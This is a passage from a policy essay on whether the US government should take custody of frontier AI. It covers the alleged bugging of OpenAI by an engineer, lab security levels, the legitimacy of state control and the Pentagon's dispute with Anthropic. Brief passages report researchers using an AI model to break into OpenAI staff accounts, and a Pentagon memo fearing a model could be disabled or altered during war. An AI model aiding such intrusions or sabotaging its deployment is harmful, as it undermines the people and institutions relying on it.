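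Many people took Alfozan for a spy because of his alleged Saudi contacts. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia and wrote that the country needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", meaning he agreed. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and child left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets a Saudi military official had paid for, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay his entire bail. Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would hold even at $10 million and called it "a blank check", as The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports.

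None of this shows that a foreign government asked for the recordings. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026), which relays CNBC's account of a court filing, notes that the filing does not state whether the royal told him to plant the device. A job offer from a prince would also be consistent with him collecting secrets to advance his own career. Prosecutors left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both.

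Prosecutors charged Alfozan only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The charge does not require them to show whom he meant to help. The espionage counts against Ding had failed on that point two months earlier. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers have pointed out that the charge is narrow, called the allegations out of character and denied that he has any covert ties to the Saudi government. They also say he gave investigators access to his phone and was due to be interviewed on 6 November for his American citizenship application.

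The case for espionage weakened in November, while the evidence of recording grew. In a motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. The prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. In a filing of 23 November, they described hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations, and a photograph of a confidential agreement with another company. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that he had apparently uploaded some recordings to Dropbox.

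Tse released Alfozan the next day on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. A prosecutor said at the same hearing that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, so further charges are possible. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that in December prosecutors asked a judge to return Alfozan to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia.

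Whatever Alfozan's motive was, OpenAI and the FBI each did what the other could not easily have done. OpenAI noticed the device, knew which employees had no reason to be near the room and had records of his questions. The FBI could arrest him, examine his personal computer and look into his family's flights. The FBI's director called such work one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", but nothing public suggests that American intelligence knew about Alfozan before OpenAI called.

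OpenAI may have caught him late. If the prosecutors are right that he recorded meetings throughout September, he made other recordings before the device behind the television, and OpenAI missed them for weeks. A government laboratory that swept its rooms for bugs and banned personal electronics, as secure government facilities usually do, would probably have caught him sooner, but a private laboratory could adopt both measures.

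### Complaints about security inside OpenAI

Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery had not surprised them. In its investigation, which The Indian Express carried in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had been warning the company's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and confusing, which gave some protection until AI agents could search it. Three people said staff often modified internal tools, such as the isolated environments for testing new models, without anyone checking the changes for security problems.

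Aschenbrenner had made a similar complaint in a 2023 internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider broke into the company's messaging system and took details about GPT-4. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI answers that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls and that the shared repository contains no model weights. It says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive research documents. This reply is compatible with much of what the anonymous sources said, though they may have grievances and some of their complaints concern the past. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI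 employees' ChatGPT accounts with the help of an Anthropic model and reached the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks.

The company has since put more people on the problem. According to Reuters, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes a smaller change, in which a quarter of the developers set aside some time to find and fix weaknesses. On 2 November OpenAI announced another security effort with Cathedral Systems, a start-up whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to attack its defences. A few days earlier, Cathedral had said that it had hacked Anthropic and reached internal discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic said that the data included business contacts and basic account records.

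Compartments and logs help against both outside intruders and disloyal staff. If an intruder with one stolen account can read the code of dozens of projects, so can the employee it belongs to.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights gave laboratories a common way to describe how well they protect the weights. It listed 38 kinds of attack, from stolen passwords to bribery and hardware tampering, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should probably stop.

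| Level | Attack it should stop | What the attacker might have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur attempt | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One expert, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading cyber power | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

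A lone employee is a level 3 threat, while a foreign agent is a level 4 or 5 threat. The agent's intelligence service can combine his access with stolen credentials, intercepted communications and software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND concluded that no laboratory could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies, partly because laboratories lack classified knowledge of attackers. Level 5 also requires equipment and methods that nobody sold at the time, such as hardware that keeps the weights secure even from the people who run the data centre.

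Laboratories and researchers have since used the scale, but no laboratory is known to have reached its top level. Google DeepMind adopted it in its safety framework in February 2025. The framework recommends stronger protection for models that could automate AI research than for those that could help with cyberattacks, but it does not show what protection is in place. The SL5 Task Force has drafted proposals for reaching level 5. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's conclusion to give an example of a goal that one company could not achieve alone.

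The figures in RAND's scale may already be out of date, since the scale rates attackers partly by how many experts they have. Hacktron's three researchers used a commercial AI model to do what might once have taken a larger team. If such help becomes common, a criminal group could attack as capably as a minor state, and a laboratory that was secure against that group in 2024 would no longer be secure. Defenders can use the same models, as OpenAI is doing, so the net effect is uncertain.

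### Security for a superintelligence project

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, goes further than RAND by examining the whole site. It argues that data centres depend on components from China that could contain backdoors or be hard to replace in a crisis. One attack it describes would cost around $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months, though the published version omits the details other experts would need to check this estimate. Gladstone also doubts that retrofitting can make existing data centres secure enough, and wants people with experience of attacking such sites to help design new ones.

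These are reasons for government help, but a change of ownership would not remove Chinese components from a laboratory's power supplies. A national project that took over the existing laboratories would inherit their buildings and suppliers. It would have to build new sites or keep the most valuable models away from the old ones, and a private company could do either with enough money and advice. The government's advantage is that it can insist on this work even when doing so delays a product by a year.

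### Can the help reach a private company?

The need for state help against foreign agents would justify custody only if private companies could not get that help, and the GE case is strong evidence that they can. The FBI ran a double agent inside GE, which remained private and did not have to hand over its engine business. Surveillance warrants and arrests also work regardless of who employs the suspect. To share classified warnings, the government can clear a few of a laboratory's security staff and give them a secure room. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 already provides for partnerships with AI companies.

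The best reply, that a company may not want the help or may ignore it, supports compulsion, which is a weaker measure than custody. Tighter access slows research, and admitting that spies have got in could hurt a share sale. The years of complaints at OpenAI, if accurate, suggest that a laboratory under commercial pressure can postpone necessary security work. Congress could require laboratories to reach a given security level, admit government inspectors and report suspected agents, and could penalize those that did not. If a company still refused, the government would have a much better reason to take control of its models.

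Intelligence agencies may also withhold their most valuable warnings from private laboratories. If a warning comes from a source inside the Ministry of State Security, a leak could get the source killed, and an agency might be more willing to share it with a general than with a chief executive whose company has foreign investors. State custody would help somewhat, but it would not make the secret safe. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off for two decades while working for the FBI, and Edward Snowden copied a vast number of files from the National Security Agency.

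### Executives without a foreign master

Counterintelligence offers little protection against a chief executive who wants power for himself. The foreign intelligence court can authorise surveillance only of a foreign power or its agents, and he may be neither. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to tap the phones of purely domestic suspects, even in national security cases. The FBI would need evidence of an ordinary crime to get a warrant to wiretap him, and he may not have committed one.

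An AI executive's foreign connections may be open and lawful. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI, and the heads of AI companies meet foreign ministers as part of their work. Counterintelligence officers look for secret contacts, stolen files and hidden payments. An executive who gave a foreign government early access to a model in return for an investment might need none of these, because he could arrange the exchange through a contract.

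## Democratic legitimacy and the chain of command

The fourth claim, about democratic legitimacy, doesn't depend on catching anyone. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Decisive military force should answer to an elected government.
2. Superintelligence would be decisive military force.
3. The chief executive of a private laboratory answers to a board and shareholders, whom the public did not elect.
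4. Therefore the government should command superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner makes this argument mostly by comparison with nuclear weapons. In *Situational Awareness* he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal, or a non-profit board that could decide to seize it. He thinks society settled this question long ago, and that the radical proposal is to leave such power with private companies. In a footnote he calls it "an enormous civilizational achievement" that the government has the biggest guns, because people now take their disputes to court instead of fighting.

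Few people would dispute the first premise. The American Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief and gives Congress the power to declare war and fund the army. The second premise is a forecast, and it may prove true only of some uses. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that nuclear weapons are unusual even among weapons, because governments oversee so much of the supply chain and the final demand. Only governments buy warheads, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI models, mostly for peaceful purposes. Aschenbrenner would eventually leave civilian uses to companies, but the same weights could also serve military uses, so a company that kept them would still have the weapon.

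The conclusion also does not follow from the premises, because a company can be accountable to the government without being run by it. Aschenbrenner replies that regulation would be too slow. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. Safety tests look ambiguous, intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights, and someone must decide whether to delay a training run by three months. A regulator that needed a year to write a rule would be useless in that situation. However, Congress could decide in advance which official may order a company to stop, and that official would not have to run the company the rest of the time.

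### What an election provides

A government project can have some kinds of legitimacy without others. One kind is authorisation by election, meaning that voters chose the person in charge or whoever appointed them. Another is accountability, meaning that courts and legislatures can find out what that person is doing and stop it. A third is limits on use, meaning rules about what nobody may do with the system, however many votes they won. A president who secretly used a frontier model to read opponents' messages would have authorisation but no accountability, and would be ignoring any limits on use.

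How much of this a national project had would depend on how it began.

| How the project begins | Authorisation by election | Accountability | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| By executive action | Through the president | Congress can hold hearings and refuse money, but does not have to approve the project first | The president sets them and can remove them |
| In secret | Through the president, but voters cannot judge what they do not know about | A few members of Congress and perhaps a secret court | Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone observes them |
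| By statute | Through the president and Congress | As much as Congress writes into the law | They last until Congress changes them |

Limits that rest on executive action are easy to remove. The Cairo Review recounts that President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, without a vote in Congress. A future president could drop executive limits on a national AGI project just as quickly, even though the president is the person they would most need to restrain.

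Executive action can also leave a company with few ways to object. According to The Cairo Review, the government gave no evidence or details of the flaw that led it to restrict Fable 5. American export law exempts most such decisions from the usual court review. Officials appointed by an elected president imposed the restriction, so it had democratic authorisation, but it had very little accountability.

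Secrecy weakens accountability further. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid its costs in the army's budget. Only a handful of congressional leaders learned its purpose, and not until 1944. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war contracts, asked about the plutonium works at Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to leave it alone, and Truman did. He received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

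Modern secret programmes have more overseers, but this may not be enough. From 2006 a secret court approved the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records, and the intelligence committees in Congress knew about it. Nobody outside the government was in a position to challenge its interpretation of the law until Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

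A statute could provide all three kinds of legitimacy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb programme from the army to five Senate-confirmed civilian commissioners and created a joint congressional committee to oversee them. Congress could do something similar for AI. But a statute provides only the legitimacy that Congress writes into it, and the 1946 Act left the decision to use the bomb to the president.

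### How a president orders a nuclear strike

The president alone can order American forces to use nuclear weapons. He may consult the secretary of defense and his senior commanders, but he needs neither their agreement nor a vote in Congress. A military aide stays near him with a briefcase that contains the war plans. To give the order, the president contacts a military command centre, chooses a plan and proves his identity by reading out a code from a card he carries.

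Officers then send a short coded message to the crews. In an underground launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers compare the message with codes from a safe and turn their keys together. Normally a crew in another launch centre must do the same before the missiles will fire. The whole process can take about five minutes.

Many people take part in a US nuclear launch, but their job is to check that the order is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, and in 2017 General John Hyten, then commander of US nuclear forces, said he would tell the president if an order was illegal. A launch crew, however, has only a few minutes and does not know the reason for the order, so it can hardly judge whether the order is legal. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came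 from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

The safeguards work much better against subordinates. In August 1945, after the second atomic bomb fell on Japan, Truman ordered that nobody drop another without his express permission. In the 1960s the government began to fit nuclear weapons with coded locks, so that an officer who had one could not set it off alone. As far as anyone knows, no American officer has ever used a nuclear weapon without authority. An AI laboratory, whether publicly or privately owned, could take similar precautions, such as splitting the keys to its model weights among several people.

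The nuclear analogy therefore supports civilian control, in which an elected person commands and the generals obey, but not a requirement that many people agree. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls for mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that "no single person or group can wield this technology unchecked", but the nuclear chain of command gives that power to one person. Since 2016 some members of Congress have tried to require a declaration of war before any American nuclear first strike, but none of their bills has passed.

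A better precedent for shared control is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner mentions as a model for an alliance of democracies. Britain and the United States agreed not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and in July 1945 Britain formally consented to its use against Japan. Britain gave up this veto in a new agreement in January 1948. By then only the United States had the bomb, so Britain had little means of enforcing the veto. A partner's veto over an American AI project would probably be just as hard to enforce unless the partner held something the project needed, such as part of the computing power.

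The main reason for giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is speed, because incoming missiles could arrive within half an hour. Few decisions about superintelligence would be so urgent. Officials considering a three-month delay to a training run can spend a day getting a second signature. Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons, since everyone notices a nuclear explosion, but a government could use a model for surveillance every day for years without the public finding out. Controls on a single launch order would not help much with that, so inspectors would need to see continuous records of how officials were using the system.

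### Institutions that have lasted for centuries

Aschenbrenner calls his case for a government chain of command "simply a Burkean argument", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who defended inherited institutions against untested designs. Aschenbrenner writes that the American military could already kill most of the country's civilians or seize power, but that laws, courts, elections and habits, such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders, together prevent it. These safeguards have survived for centuries, and no AI company's rules have a comparable record.

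This is the best part of his argument, but that record comes from a world in which rulers needed many people to cooperate. If a chief executive with superintelligence could do without his employees, a president could do without many of his soldiers and officials. A general's refusal would not matter if a machine carried out the order instead. The project itself, a few merged laboratories working under emergency rules in the desert, would also be the sort of untested design that Burke distrusted, even if old institutions supervised it.

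American tradition includes both direct state control and strict public regulation of a private monopoly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes private AI development as a departure from the way governments handled nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. However, the American government controlled the telephone system for only about a year, from 1918 to 1919. For most of the twentieth century, AT&T, a regulated private company, ran most of it.

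### Five days at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner writes that special AI lab governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested." He is evidently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and took him back five days later.

OpenAI was then controlled by a non-profit, whose board had a duty to its mission and not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, without giving an example. Investors pressed for his return over the weekend. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman.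 The staff also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

Altman returned the following week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. In March 2024 OpenAI said an outside law firm had found that the directors acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

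The episode shows that a board can have full legal power over a chief executive and still be unable to use it. In practice Altman depended on the staff and on Microsoft, neither of which represented the public. This supports the third premise, and suggests that it may even exaggerate how far a chief executive answers to his board. But this is only one case, and the directors explained themselves badly and did not accuse Altman of trying to seize power. Employees might have supported a board that produced evidence of a crime. The episode also makes another of Aschenbrenner's fears look less likely, that a "random nonprofit board" might seize control of a decisive weapon, since OpenAI's board could not keep control of its own company for a week.

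If AI systems come to do most of a laboratory's work, a threat by the staff to walk out will carry much less weight. The advantage in such a dispute will then lie with whoever controls the computers, which could be the board or the chief executive.

In 2026, the leading AI companies differ considerably in who controls them. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its non-profit, which began with about 26 percent of the shares, can appoint and dismiss the directors, but the two boards have mostly the same members. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of its directors, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose two founders hold just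 over half the votes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the company's votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote him.

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, doubt that anyone believes the two companies put their missions before profit, as their governance structures supposedly require. A stock market listing would force them to disclose more, but the new shareholders would mostly want a return on their money. Elected officials already have some influence. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected, negotiated safety conditions before they let OpenAI's reorganisation go ahead. The third premise leaves out that a chief executive answers to the law as well as to his board, although the law may not yet require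 much of him.

### Private ownership as a check on the state

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects the idea that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He opposes both outright government ownership and milder arrangements, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

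Part of Thierer's objection is economic. Officials would have to choose which companies and methods deserved support, and companies would spend their efforts on pleasing officials. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run it, concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that it should be abolished. This problem also affects legitimacy, because a national project that depended on a few laboratories for its knowledge might end up serving the executives it was supposed to command.

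Thierer also fears for free speech, because whoever controls a widely used model can influence what people read and learn. He accuses the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission of threatening broadcasters' licences over news coverage, and expects officials to put similar pressure on AI companies. The R Street Institute essay also cites the government's special stake in U.S. Steel, which the Trump administration used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The government had justified this stake on national security grounds, so the case suggests that officials can easily use a power for other purposes once they have it.

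Thierer concludes that competing models are "important safeguards against concentrated power". His argument becomes more persuasive when one considers who could stop a company or a government from misusing its model. A company faces police, courts and an army that it doesn't control, while a government is checked mainly by other parts of itself. As long as a company holds the model, officials have to ask for it and the company may refuse, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. This helps even if the company is neither wise nor public-spirited, provided its interests differ from the government's.

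Aschenbrenner replies that nobody would keep the government's nuclear power in check with "lots of private companies with their own nuclear arsenals". More owners mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each of five companies has a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of its best model to a thief or a rogue leader. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses control in a given year is almost 10 percent. A single government project would be less likely to fail even if it were four times as risky as any one company.

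The case for state custody depends on how easily others could resist a failure as well as on how likely the failure is. Having fewer owners of frontier models is better for preventing biological attacks, because one misuse could kill millions and rival models could not undo it, but having more owners is better for stopping an attempt to seize power, because rivals with similar models can resist.

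Private ownership also works as a check only while the state is stronger than the company. Thierer treats AI as a new information technology, like the internet, and his argument is convincing for the models of 2026. But Aschenbrenner describes AI as a weapon that would make the present American arsenal obsolete. If he is right, the first company to build it would have little reason to fear the police or the army, and Thierer's taxes and regulations would not restrain it.

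### Whom the public trusts

Polls give some idea of whether Americans would accept a government project as acting on their behalf. They cannot settle who should command such a system, because a popular arrangement may still lack court oversight and limits on power.

The survey closest to the question of custody appears in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). In March and April 2025, the researchers asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half preferred a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. The US government alone and private firms each had moderate support. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would be a public-private partnership of a kind,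 but people who chose a government-business partnership may have imagined a more equal one.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults on who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies in fourth place. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI, published the survey.

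Americans seem particularly reluctant to put the president in charge. Only 11 percent of voters in a Fox News poll wanted the president to oversee AI, fewer than chose the technology industry, the states or Congress (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found more support for federal than for state leadership on regulation, but did not ask which branch of the federal government should lead (*AI Topline*, 2026). In a poll for ITIF, a technology think tank, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with just 22 percent (*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026).

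In polls about disputes between the government and a company, which side people favor depends on what the government wants. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked about a company that opposed certain military uses of its software, and more than twice as many voters sided with the company as with the military. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked about disputes over safety, and people preferred the government by about three to one.

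| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | Technology industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| ITIF | 1,976 adults, February 2026 | Whom do you trust most on AI decisions? | Independent board 22%, military 14%, AI companies 14%, not sure 25% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 people, February to March 2026 | Should the federal government or state governments take the lead on regulating AI? | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
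| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, March 2026 | What should happen if a company objects to some military uses of its AI? | Company decides 42%, compromise 23%, military may use it anyway 17% |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |

The results of the last two polls are compatible, since in both, people tended to support whichever side wanted to restrict the technology. In the Verasight survey, 81 percent would let the federal government block the release of an AI system that it found to pose a risk. In the ITIF poll, however, 45 percent opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply with the government, while 35 percent supported it. Giving the government the power to stop a company would fit these opinions better than having it take the company's place.

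Trust also depends on the party in power. In the Change Research poll, Democrats sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon by 78 to 4 percent, while Republicans sided with the Pentagon by 62 to 14. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. A national project would have to last through changes of president, and each change would probably alter which half of the country trusted it.

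Many people also have no opinion yet. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a particular model was safe, 56 percent said they did not know enough about the situation. The most popular form of state involvement may be a financial stake. Verasight found that 69 percent supported a senator's proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and 64 percent did when the question named the senator as Sanders. Neither version of the question covered who should command the models.

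## How a private laboratory could pass into government hands

An American government that wanted custody of a frontier model could try four routes.

| Route | What the government gains | Who must consent | How a court could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or joint venture | The access and control that the company signs away | The company, and Congress for the money | By blocking a merger that breaks antitrust law |
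| Defense Production Act order | Priority delivery, and perhaps a say over where computing power goes | Nobody, while the Act is in force | By ruling that the order goes beyond the Act |
| Statute with compensation | Anything up to full ownership | Congress and the president | Seldom, though a court can set the price |
| Emergency seizure | Immediate possession | Nobody | By ruling that no law allows it |

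### Agreements and orders

The government could use a contract, which needs no new law, to buy its own copy of a model, a say in who works on it or a veto over its release. A joint venture would go further and move the company's weights and researchers into a new body under official control. Merging several laboratories would normally invite an antitrust suit because they compete with each other, but the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they make a voluntary agreement under government supervision. Any such agreement needs a willing company, and a chief executive who wanted the model for himself would presumably not sign one.

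The same Act gives government orders priority and lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which might allow him to move computing power from one laboratory to another. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

These powers are hard to apply to AI models. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may normally refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its usual terms of sale. A laboratory could argue that a model without safeguards is a different product, and that its limits on use are among its usual terms. The department can override these exceptions, and the laboratory could then ask a court whether the Act allows this. Even if the government won, it would receive only what it ordered, and the company would still choose its staff, keep the weights and serve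 its other customers. The original Act of 1950 also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

### A statute that pays the owners

Congress could take a laboratory without its owners' consent. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, which usually means the market price. Courts interpret "public use" broadly, so a lawsuit would probably be about the price. Model weights and training methods would also count as property, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under this rule.

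A statute is the slowest route, but it is the only one that can settle every question at once. Congress could decide who may access the weights, who inspects the project and which uses of the model are banned for everyone. It could also take control of access without taking the company's shares, which might cost much less because courts often require no compensation for a regulation that leaves the owner with a valuable business.

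### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a weapons shortage, so hours before the strike was due to begin he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which neither approved nor forbade it. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The government returned the mills to their owners, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

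Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president could seize the mills only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gave him the power, and neither did. Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when it conflicts with what Congress wants. In 1947 Congress had considered giving the government power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. A court could similarly read the lapse of the requisition power in 1953 as a sign that Congress does not want the president to seize AI laboratories.

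Some narrower seizure laws survive. A 1948 law lets the president take over a company's plant if the company refuses to fill an order for goods Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic programme. A model that millions of civilians use would probably not qualify, though a purely military version might.

The steel companies got their mills back within eight weeks. A court could return a laboratory just as quickly, but by then officials could have copied the weights and learned the training methods, and no judge could easily check that they had deleted every copy.

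### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest thing to a real test of these powers began as a disagreement over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company had relaxed its usual rules to let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but it had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The defence department had not found these limits alarming. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

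That autumn the department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

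On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both too dangerous to buy from and too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

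The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that depended on them six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether a court would have upheld its use.

A formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems. In effect, the department treated the whole company as a possible rogue insider. The department based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "we are very close here".

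### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of them on 27 August and made permanent an order that had blocked it since March, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She found that the government had retaliated against the company for public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and misused the law. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had it.

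In April the federal appeals court in Washington, which was reviewing the other designation, refused to suspend it. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

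The majority relied on Anthropic's statement that it trains restrictions into Claude, whereas Lin had described the two disputed limits as purely contractual. Both descriptions can be true if Claude also refuses some tasks of its own accord. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority considered it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. That is true of every company that sells AI to the government. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

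The best defence of the department is Thayer's argument, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. A commander has reason to worry about a model that might refuse an order. That worry is a reason to buy a different model, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it hardly justifies forbidding contractors to use Claude in unrelated work.

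On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear the case, with all its judges if necessary. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by late November.

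### What the pressure achieved

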